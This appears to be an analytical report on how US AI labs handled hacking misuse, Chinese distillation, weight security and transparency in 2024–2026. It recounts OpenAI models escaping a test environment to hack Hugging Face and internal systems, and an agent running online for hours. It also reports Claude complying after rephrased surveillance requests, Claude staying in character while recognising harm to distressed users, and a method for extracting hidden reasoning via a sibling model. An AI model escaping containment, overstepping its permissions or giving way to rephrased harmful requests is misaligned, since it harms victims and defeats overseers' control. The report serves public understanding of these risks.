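Claude refused some of these requests, but not consistently. For example, it declined to write a report for suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had complied over many sessions in another of these cases.

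### Three ways to judge uplift

In 2024 OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what hackers could already do with public tools that don't use AI. This is the right comparison for measuring how much a model helps hackers, but OpenAI based its conclusion on earlier tests with outside security experts and did not measure how much the five groups had gained.

Anthropic judges how much AI helps attackers by an attack's speed, scale and depth. In one criminal case, attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but Anthropic did not say how long they would have taken without Claude. Similarly, the Changsha group found a dozen or more possible flaws, but nobody knows how many it would have found unaided.

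Google mostly describes which stages of an attack involved AI and how much people still had to do. It was stricter about propaganda, asking whether the AI-generated material had appeared in public and whether AI had made something new possible. In May 2026, it said it had not seen the material that Gemini users generated appear in public, and that AI had brought no breakthrough.

The labs' conclusions are therefore hard to compare. OpenAI called the help from its models "limited" in 2024, and Anthropic said in 2026 that AI had "collapsed" the gap between state hackers and individuals, but the two labs used different standards. The change in the tasks is easier to establish, because running commands inside a victim's network plainly goes further than translating a paper. Even so, Anthropic said that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI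 had mainly made familiar attacks cheaper and faster.

### How China compares

The table counts cases from four parts of Anthropic's September 2026 report, grouped by where the operators came from or, for some criminals, what language they spoke. It leaves out scams, biological misuse and distillation.

| Type of misuse | China | Russia or Russian-speaking | Iran | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
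| Influence operations | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Weapons | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four Iranian cases that Anthropic's report lists under surveillance also involved malware or research into software flaws, so its count of zero Iranian hacking cases partly reflects how Anthropic grouped them. Because Anthropic chose which cases to include, the counts can't show how often each country's hackers use Claude, but they don't support the idea that Chinese hackers dominate. China accounts for a larger share of the surveillance and weapons cases than of the hacking cases.

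Some other hacking cases were more damaging than the Chinese one. The Russian espionage operator GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, compared with the three successes Anthropic described for the Changsha group.

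Google has reported similar activity. The North Korean group APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The Iranian group APT42 used AI to find official email addresses and research its targets' potential business partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Criminals were behind the first zero-day exploit that Google believes a hacker developed with AI.

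In November 2026, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). They used a system called exploit_agent, which left conspicuous traces because it favoured speed over stealth. Google's claim that this attack was the first is compatible with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 a year earlier, in which people still approved the main steps.

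Only some press coverage puts China first. One article on Google's September 2026 report was headlined *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026), but SiliconANGLE's story on the same report led with a suspected criminal who had compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) emphasised attackers with few resources. CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's report put the Russian campaign ahead of the Changsha group. These are only a few articles, not a survey of the coverage. China's prominence in the American debate over AI and hacking seems to be due mainly to one case, GTG-1002, which led to a congressional hearing.

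### What a lab cannot see

Google reported in September 2026 that UNC6508, a group it links to China, was probably running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. In that setup, the victims pay for the computing power, and no AI company can read the prompts because labs can monitor only the models they run. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as saying the group's choice of targets was "aligned with the strategic interests" of China, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

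Google has sources that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Its reports draw on both Gemini's logs and break-in investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant. A lab with only its own logs would have missed UNC6508's use of open models.

Hackers also divide their work among providers. OpenAI said that the two apparently Chinese operations in its February 2025 report had used, or tried to use, another American lab's models too. In the criminal zero-day case, Google inferred from the code's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score that the hackers had used an AI model, but it did not think the model was Gemini. Labs can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda network. Stolen accounts also make users harder to identify. The French-speaking activist used other customers' API keys for a month, which made the activity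 look like theirs.

The effects on victims are often just as hard to establish. A lab may see stolen records pass through its model, but it usually can't tell whether the victim noticed the theft or what the hackers later did with the data. Banned users also keep what they have already made. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. The Changsha group presumably still has its exploits.

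These blind spots make it risky to infer trends from the number of Chinese cases. Chinese hackers can now use capable Chinese open-weight models, so fewer cases on Claude or Gemini could mean fewer attacks or less use of American services. UNC6508 partly supports Graham's warning to Congress about attacks that American labs would not see coming, although Google still found the group's activity without being able to read its prompts.

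## Did the rivalry make the labs more secure?

American labs can't stop hackers from running open-weight models, but they control access to their own services and servers. In 2025 and 2026 they added defences to both. Chinese copying prompted most of the new protection for models' answers. Measures to protect model weights had more varied causes, and OpenAI made its largest changes of 2026 after trouble with its own models.

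### Reasoning under seal

OpenAI began hiding o1's reasoning traces in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 did not prompt this defence. But later attempts to recover the hidden text led the labs to strengthen the defence.

Labs that hide a model's reasoning still have to let the model reuse it in later requests, so they give the customer's software an encrypted copy or a coded reference. In 2026, copiers exploited this at OpenAI and Anthropic by getting the model to write out the reasoning in a new conversation.

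Javaheri and colleagues used the same weakness to get full traces for their experiments, by attaching the hidden reasoning to a request to another model from the same company. GPT-5.6-luna read out GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 read out Claude Sonnet 4.6's. More than 99 percent of the extracted traces were within about 1 percent of the length the provider had reported for the original. A matching length doesn't prove that every word was right, and the traces were short, with a median of 430 tokens even at Sonnet's maximum effort. But a summary would rarely have had the right length, so the team very probably had the full text. A lab therefore has to secure every model that can read the hidden reasoning, not only the one that wrote it.

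Johnson reported that OpenAI had warned that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, although experiments by Javaheri's team suggest that summaries still give a copier much of the benefit.

Anthropic also limited what customers can edit. Software that uses a model through an API usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a copier can rewrite earlier messages to make the model reveal its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the messages, instructions or tools that came before the reasoning. This blocks a common technique, but only for new accounts, and resellers also use keys stolen from established customers. Anthropic has not said how many attempts the restriction has stopped, and there appears to be no outside test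 of it.

### More defences, more copying

Anthropic had already built several classifiers to recognise copying when it made its first accusations in February 2026, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable in June. The copying it reported still grew. In February it counted just over 16 million exchanges. Its September totals for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi come to nearly twelve times as many:

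$$151 + 23 + 12.1 + 3.4 + 0.4 \approx 190 \text{ million}$$

Better detection may explain part of the increase, since a lab can count only the copying it finds. But Anthropic did not stop Alibaba's campaign as soon as it found it. It told senators about the campaign on June 10, yet its count for the campaign runs into July. At the peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A busy coding agent can produce that much traffic, so Anthropic did not necessarily miss an obvious warning, but its defences still let thousands of accounts work at that rate.

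Anthropic may also have let some campaigns continue to study them. It caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and valued the "unprecedented visibility" this gave it into how a copier gets from collecting data to launching a model. Anthropic has not published how long each campaign ran before it blocked it, or what share of the copiers' requests got a useful answer, and outsiders would need both figures to judge the classifiers.

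The copiers have adapted as well. According to eSecurity Planet, the NSA, CISA and FBI found that copiers switched automatically to another access route after a block and tested whether a provider had altered its model's behaviour. The agencies advise altering suspected copiers' answers without telling them, but such tests could defeat that defence. The tests also suggest that copiers worry about altered answers, which is modest evidence that the defence can hurt them.

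### Zhipu's retreat from Fable

Anthropic's clearest success was Zhipu's decision to give up on copying Fable's hacking skills. But Zhipu gave up because of Fable's cyber safeguards, which limit what the model will do for any hacker, and not because of the safeguards Anthropic had built against copying. Anthropic had reason to build the cyber safeguards even if no Chinese developer had ever copied Claude, because Russian spies and extortion gangs were using its models too. Those safeguards would have done much less to stop someone who wanted Fable's answers on maths or ordinary programming.

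Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model. Protecting one model does little to prevent copying if the copier can use another that is nearly as good.

Anthropic reported no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model from the public is probably the most reliable protection against distillation, but it also means giving up most potential customers.

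### Warnings between competitors

If copiers move from one lab to another, the labs can protect themselves better by warning each other. Some cooperation did take place, even though a lab may benefit commercially when a copier targets its competitor instead.

Anthropic shared its technical indicators with cloud providers and other labs, and OpenAI reported the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum. The labs had founded the Forum in 2023, so their cooperation didn't begin with DeepSeek, but copying gave them a common problem with details worth exchanging, such as the trick with encrypted reasoning.

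It is harder to tell whether the warnings arrived in time. Anthropic says Moonshot used that trick on Claude in a campaign between May and July. OpenAI first noticed similar activity on July 1 and did not stop it until July 28. If Anthropic had already found the trick by then, a prompt warning might have spared OpenAI some of those weeks. But Anthropic did not say when it found the trick, whom it told, or whether it had warned the lab Zhipu moved to. It said only that it shared intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate".

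The US government wants more of this cooperation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) lists intelligence sharing across organisations as one of three remedies in the agencies' September advisory, along with detection and altered answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the White House memo of April 2026 an early government step against distillation. The rivalry probably made a difference here, because without the concern about China, the NSA would have had little reason to advise private companies on protecting their models' answers from competitors.

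### Who could steal the weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the think tank RAND, sets out a widely used scale for weight security. The scale has five levels, based on which attackers a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't target the lab specifically |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
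| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 standard ("AI Safety Level 3") in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its own safety policy called for the standard because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The standard combined filters against such misuse with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

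Anthropic said that ASL-3 should stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and state programmes that target many organisations. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, and insiders who have, or can get, lasting access to the systems that process model weights. This puts ASL-3 near RAND's third level, but with less protection against insiders. So by Anthropic's own account, the standard was not meant to stop a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, the threat that dominates its public warnings about China.

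OpenAI has been less explicit about which attackers it can keep out. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes many new controls but does not name a class of attacker they should withstand. No frontier lab appears to have publicly claimed it could protect its weights from a leading state's best hackers.

The rivalry's most direct effect on weight security was probably at OpenAI in 2025. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises a Financial Times report, OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It vetted staff more thoroughly and controlled sensitive information more strictly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* mentions biometric access controls and a rule that employees could discuss a secret project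 only with colleagues cleared for it. OpenAI had applied that rule to o1 before R1 existed.

All of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) adds that OpenAI denied acting because of its competition. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of collecting answers through the API. If the newspaper's sources were right, it responded with controls, such as fingerprint scanners, that don't prevent such collection but do make theft by an employee or intruder harder.

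There is little public evidence about how often anyone tries to steal weights. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that current protection was probably insufficient. He cited a 2025 report in which the company Gladstone AI said insiders believe that states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but he did not cite a confirmed theft. If Chinese developers had the weights of Claude or GPT, they could run the models on their own computers and collect as many answers and reasoning traces as they liked, so their heavy use of fake accounts suggests that they don't have the weights of the newest models. But China's intelligence services might have stolen weights without giving them to companies.

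The evidence about insiders and break-in attempts is firmer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023, including details of how Google runs its AI data centres. Mahmood points out that such secrets are hard to protect because many employees need them. He also cites an October 2024 OpenAI report about a Chinese group that sent personalised phishing emails to OpenAI employees. Both cases began before R1, so the labs had good reason to guard against Chinese spies before they had a serious Chinese competitor.

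### The labs' own models

One measure reported in 2025 was OpenAI's policy of keeping its internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The Decoder describes this as a way to keep model weights from leaking. In July 2026 it became clear that the policy had exceptions or gaps. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had also compromised parts of its internal research systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

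The incident led OpenAI to do more security work than it is known to have done because of China. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated programs that run model-written code, cut back standing access rights and collected more security logs. A new monitoring system checks models' activity as they work and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. It wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and did not mention China.

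OpenAI's own safety policy gave it a second reason to act. In August, OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached the policy's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model, whether or not China has a comparable one.

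These measures did not prevent another incident. In September an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The two times are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor has noticed the problem and given the order.

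This work should also help against Chinese hackers. A skilled human intruder might have been able to follow the same path through OpenAI's research systems as in the July incident. An intruder who took over one research program would face the same isolated networks, reduced access rights and closer monitoring as a misbehaving model. Sending the weights out would also be harder from a system with no internet connection. But isolation does much less against an employee whose job includes handling the weights. It would not have stopped someone like Ding from taking documents he was allowed to read.

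Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Laws gave the labs another reason to improve security. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety and security practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI code of practice. The labs would therefore probably have strengthened their internal security considerably by the end of 2026 even without a Chinese competitor.

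### Attention and haste

Work on copying could have taken people and money away from protecting weights or watching for insiders. Outsiders can't measure this because the labs don't publish how they divide their security spending. The two kinds of work need partly different staff. At Anthropic, the threat intelligence team investigates copying together with the team that builds safeguards against misuse, while the chief information security officer is responsible for the weights. He said in 2023 that protecting them took almost half of his time, but that was long before the dispute over distillation and doesn't show how much time they get now. There is also no sign that work on copying drew resources from other security work at OpenAI in 2026, since the company delayed its own research to secure its systems in the same summer that it was fighting the July copying campaign.

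The focus on copying may, however, have drawn public attention away from other threats. Anthropic has published detailed counts of suspicious exchanges, but no lab appears to publish comparable figures on attempts to steal weights or on investigations of its own staff. Politicians who hear about "theft" mainly through Anthropic's counts could easily conclude that stricter account checks would solve the problem.

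Concern about Chinese spies could also push the labs towards crude vetting. Mahmood warns that Beijing can pressure Chinese nationals, and cites an estimate that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China. The pressure is real, but a Chinese degree is weak evidence that someone will steal. A lab that distrusted more than a third of the country's best researchers would also struggle to recruit enough people for its security work.

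Some evidence suggests that competition worked against security, though most of it concerns competition among American labs. Before July 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all of the training runs in which its models used tools, saying it had concentrated on the riskiest ones. A company in less of a hurry might have monitored them all before giving its models tools, but OpenAI did not cite haste as a reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that in August Anthropic argued its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

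OpenAI's pauses show that a lab can slow down for security even when its closest competitor does not. But the pauses were short, and at least the August one did not cover all training. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made long delays more costly. They would have felt pressure to avoid delays even without Chinese competition, but a Chinese developer only a few months behind probably made that pressure stronger.

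## Did the labs become more open or more closed?

American AI labs publish far more about the misuse of their models than they did before 2024, but they show less of what the models write while working on a problem. Competition from Chinese developers didn't start either change. Before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and Microsoft had reported on state hackers, and OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning. But the copying dispute added a new kind of disclosure and gave the labs a reason to hide more.

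### Threat reports compared

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002 gave defenders nothing to search for. Anthropic improved on this in its September 2026 report, which listed indicators of compromise for the Russian espionage group, the ShinyHunters criminals and several other operations. It listed none for the Changsha group, although that group had tried to break into security devices at government organisations, whose staff could have used such a list.

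In the case of the fake dating apps, Anthropic also explained what it was leaving out. It published infrastructure that it believed the operators controlled, but gave the details of how the apps got past store review to Apple and Google instead of publishing them.

In the same case, Claude played the apps' invented personas in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. In one of its frankest admissions, Anthropic said that Claude's reasoning in a few of those exchanges showed it recognised the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but that it stayed in character.

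The table compares the three labs' reports on hacking and other misuse.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for attribution | Account data, behaviour and users' own requests; sometimes only a confidence level | Account activity, often with cautious wording; grounds withheld for Moonshot | Gemini logs, Mandiant's investigations and older records on hacking groups |
| Indicators | Published for several 2026 cases, but not for GTG-1002 or the Changsha group | Published in some cases | Often offered to registered users of its threat-intelligence service |
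| Victims | Often counts targets, and sometimes break-ins | Rarely counts them | Usually describes them by country or industry |
| Failures admitted | Claude complied in several harmful operations | A bug exposed hidden reasoning | Gemini helped APT27 write software |
| Outside support | Microsoft had described the Russian group's method | Microsoft took part in the 2024 investigation | Mandiant sees victims' systems, but Google owns it |

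None of the three appears to have an independent reviewer check its reports before publication.

Established security companies usually investigate from the victim's side, examining the malware and network traffic left by a break-in. They often publish indicators so that others can find the same attacker. A lab sees how the attacker planned the operation and wrote the tools, but may never learn whether the attack worked.

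The two kinds of evidence are most convincing together. The Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI reported in October 2025 overlapped with a hacking group that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had tracked through its phishing emails. Nobody has published a comparable match for GTG-1002.

No law appears to require labs to publish threat reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These are mainly incidents involving death or injury, catastrophic damage, or a model deceiving its own developer. An espionage campaign with a handful of victims would probably not qualify. The European Union's voluntary code of practice commits companies that sign it to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but not to the public. A lab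 could stop publishing threat reports, or leave out an embarrassing case, without breaking either set of rules.

### What hidden reasoning costs

In October 2026, Anthropic published some evidence that hiding a model's reasoning makes copying less useful. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, a model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 percent.

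How much protection this gives depends on the student's score before training. The summaries removed about four-fifths of the benefit of copying if that score was 70 percent, but only about a fifth if it was 40 percent.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also cites early evidence that its newer methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Those methods somewhat disadvantage honest customers too, who already pay for reasoning they can't read in full. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the full trace might show which instruction it misunderstood, while a summary might leave that out.

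The restriction on editing earlier messages applies to API accounts created after August 31, 2026, and some developers have to rewrite their software because of it. It could cause problems for programs that shorten long conversations or remove confidential passages before the next request. Older Claude models can't read newer models' reasoning, so a customer who switches to an older model halfway through a task may lose the work already done.

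许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with an error rate that low. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers can therefore pay for a legitimate request and get no answer. If the error rate were just under 0.1 percent, a company that sent a million ordinary requests would pay for almost 1,000 that were wrongly blocked. The errors probably mostly affect people whose work resembles copying, such as those who ask for detailed explanations.

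Without traces, outside safety researchers also lose a way to investigate why a model acted as it did. In the dating-app case, someone who saw only Claude's messages could not tell whether it had missed the signs of distress or had noticed them and carried on. Anthropic could tell because it had the reasoning. The difference affects the remedy, since Anthropic would have to teach Claude to recognise the harm in the first case and to act on what it had recognised in the second.

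Reasoning traces are an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, since they can leave out things that influenced it. OpenAI has also argued that hiding traces can help safety. When it released o1 in 2024, it wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to be fit for users to read. A model trained to produce presentable reasoning might learn to leave out its real intentions. But OpenAI also gave competitive advantage as a reason. The safety argument supports hiding traces from ordinary users, but a lab could do that and still show them to researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

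Some outsiders do get access to reasoning traces, but the labs decide who. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, GPT-5's reasoning traces for an evaluation. When Anthropic began summarising Claude's reasoning that year, it told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

Javaheri and colleagues got their traces without such an arrangement, by having one Claude model read out another's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's new limits make that harder for researchers as well as copiers. An academic who wants full traces without asking a lab's permission can use open-weight models, and many of the most capable of those are Chinese. These are only a partial substitute, because results from Kimi or DeepSeek may not hold for Claude or GPT.

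### Worse answers without warning

US agencies have advised labs to alter the answers they give suspected copiers without telling them, which would add another kind of concealment. Copiers would be less likely to notice the change and look for another way in, but wrongly suspected customers would not know about it either. A company might rely on a shallow analysis that it believed was Claude's best work, and it could not appeal because it would not know that its answers had been altered. A researcher who compared models from an ordinary account might publish a score that was too low. The Next Web objected that the labs would be degrading service for people against whom they had proved nothing. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether the advice applies to them, now that it is public.

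The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom they want labs to inform of any changes. Labs can do that only if they know who these people are. Toner told the Senate that academics and other outside researchers commonly distil the major companies' models, and that people largely regard this as legitimate. A doctoral student who does so from a personal account could look like someone copying a model on a small scale. Registering researchers would reduce such mistakes, but it would also tell labs which accounts were testing them. If those accounts then got unaltered answers, the tests would not show what customers suspected of copying received.

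Altered answers would also reach the students, professors and hobbyists who buy access through resellers. These buyers are breaking Anthropic's rules, but most are not training a competing model.

No lab appears to have said publicly that it follows the agencies' advice. Their silence is weak evidence that none does, since announcing it would defeat the purpose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged as distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user.

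But Anthropic used hidden changes for a related purpose in the same model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Fable's system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety testing. If someone asked for help developing a frontier language model, such as with the systems used to train one, Anthropic would make Fable less effective without telling them. It could do so by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

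The system card ran to 319 pages, and Anthropic left this safeguard out of its launch post. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers objected within hours of the release. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House science office that now leads the accusations against China, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The episode lasted about two days and came three months before the agencies recommended something similar.

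Labs have a legitimate security reason for not telling users when a safeguard is triggered. People who try to get around a safeguard often send many versions of a request and learn from each refusal. They learn less from an answer that is only slightly worse. In remarks that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, and that making them robust takes time.

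That argument should apply even more strongly to hacking and biological weapons, where a mistake could kill people. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic was inconsistent, using visible safeguards for those risks and a hidden one for work that might help its competitors. Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers would build equally risky systems without adequate protection, but critics understandably suspected a commercial motive.

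A safeguard is also harder to correct when users aren't told it has been applied. In the past, users complained when they saw that Anthropic had wrongly blocked them, and their complaints helped make its classifiers more accurate. After Anthropic made the Fable safeguard visible, one commenter on the same essay described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but under the agencies' advice many wrongly suspected customers would not notice either, so they would have no reason to complain.

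### The users in the evidence

Attribution usually requires a lab to examine its users' activity, and sometimes what they wrote. Anthropic published the Changsha students' province and department, and the names of the companies where one of them had interned and was seeking work. It did not name the students, but classmates might recognise them. That risk may be justified to expose people who stole other students' personal data. Publishing these details would be much harder to defend if Anthropic had identified the wrong people.

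The customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed have a stronger complaint, because they had not chosen to use Claude and Anthropic then described some of their data in public. Anthropic left out some details, such as the credentials for the Russian government database and the name of the agency involved. It wrote that it did not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers, but did not say whether it had tried to warn any of them itself.

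Labs can sometimes identify a company without publishing what anyone typed, as Anthropic did in February when it used metadata and timing to name MiniMax. But accusations based on such evidence are the hardest for outsiders to check. Critics who ask Anthropic to prove that Moonshot relayed its customers' requests are in effect asking it to show some of those requests to someone else. Letting a reviewer bound to secrecy examine them would harm the users less than publishing them.

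### Who hears first, and about whom

Officials have often heard the labs' findings before the public did. OpenAI sent Congress a memo on DeepSeek and Anthropic sent it a letter on Alibaba, and the public learned of both through the press.

Telling the authorities first is normal when victims need time to protect themselves. That reason fits Anthropic's private sharing of its GTG-1002 indicators better than it fits the Alibaba letter. The letter went to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, who could do little to stop Alibaba's accounts. The committee oversees export controls, which Anthropic wanted to tighten, and its senators could change the law.

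Anthropic has also been more willing to name Chinese companies than American ones. It did not name the American lab that Zhipu turned to after giving up on Fable, although that lab's customers might have wanted to know. Anthropic may have withheld the name out of courtesy, or to avoid attracting more attackers to the lab.

In the Fable episode in June, Anthropic planned to silently give some of its customers weaker answers, and mentioned this only in the system card. In September, it criticised Moonshot and DeepSeek for silently giving customers another model's answers. The Chinese companies' alleged conduct was worse in one important respect, because it exposed customers' data to a third party. But customers in both cases would have been misled about what they were getting.

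The labs have disclosed some of their own failures. OpenAI has published more about how its models attacked Hugging Face, and what it changed afterwards, than about why it linked a copying campaign to Moonshot.

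## Did the labs gain from the accusations?

A lab that accuses a Chinese competitor of copying can benefit even if the accusation is true. The accusation may make customers wary of the competitor's models and lead the government to restrict them. In 2026 the American labs won strong statements from the White House and sanctions bills in both houses of Congress. But as far as the public record shows, by early December the US government had not punished any developer for copying.

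### Prices and shares

On a standard set of tests, Anthropic's Fable cost nearly three times as much per task as Moonshot's K3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 9 percent more than K3. At these prices, Anthropic had more to lose than OpenAI if customers decided Chinese models were good enough.

Market shares are harder to establish. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI work, but he relied on a website about AI tools. It is hard to count what people do with downloaded models. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a second-quarter investment research note, put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54 percent. Its analysts thought open-weight models were closing the gap in test scores but could not easily replace a tool that companies had built into their own systems.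 Shortly after K3's release, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices. Chinese models threatened those prices, but there is little sign that they had already taken Anthropic's best customers.

Anthropic also had to consider investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the required documents (Anthropic, 2026), and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the filing's warnings about China. Anthropic told investors that copying could make its products less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper ones. Its complaint was partly about this harm to its business, though it also mentioned national security.

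The warning could worry investors because it means that competitors can copy some of what makes Claude valuable. But it also suggests that those competitors caught up partly by copying, which is more reassuring than if they could build equally good models by themselves.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wanted tight limits on chip sales to China before it accused anyone of copying. In January 2026, the Trump administration began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In February, Anthropic argued that distillation undermines export controls by giving Chinese labs another way to close the gap with US labs.

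That point could support either side of the debate about chips. If a developer can make up for missing chips by copying, chip controls achieve less than their supporters hoped. But pre-training needs many chips, even though fine-tuning on copied answers needs few, so a shortage would still limit the model that the copier starts with. This is a reasonable argument for chip controls, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone copied Claude.

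In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic asked senators to "penalize bad behavior". It pointed out that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States, Uren reported.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fuller list of requests on the company's website on July 27. He asked the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. He called the copying operations "backed by an authoritarian state". Six weeks later, the US agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the operations.

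Amodei was answering people who accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not address his main security concerns. Others did want a ban, and TechInformed reported that after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill under which an American who downloaded the model could face up to 20 years in prison.

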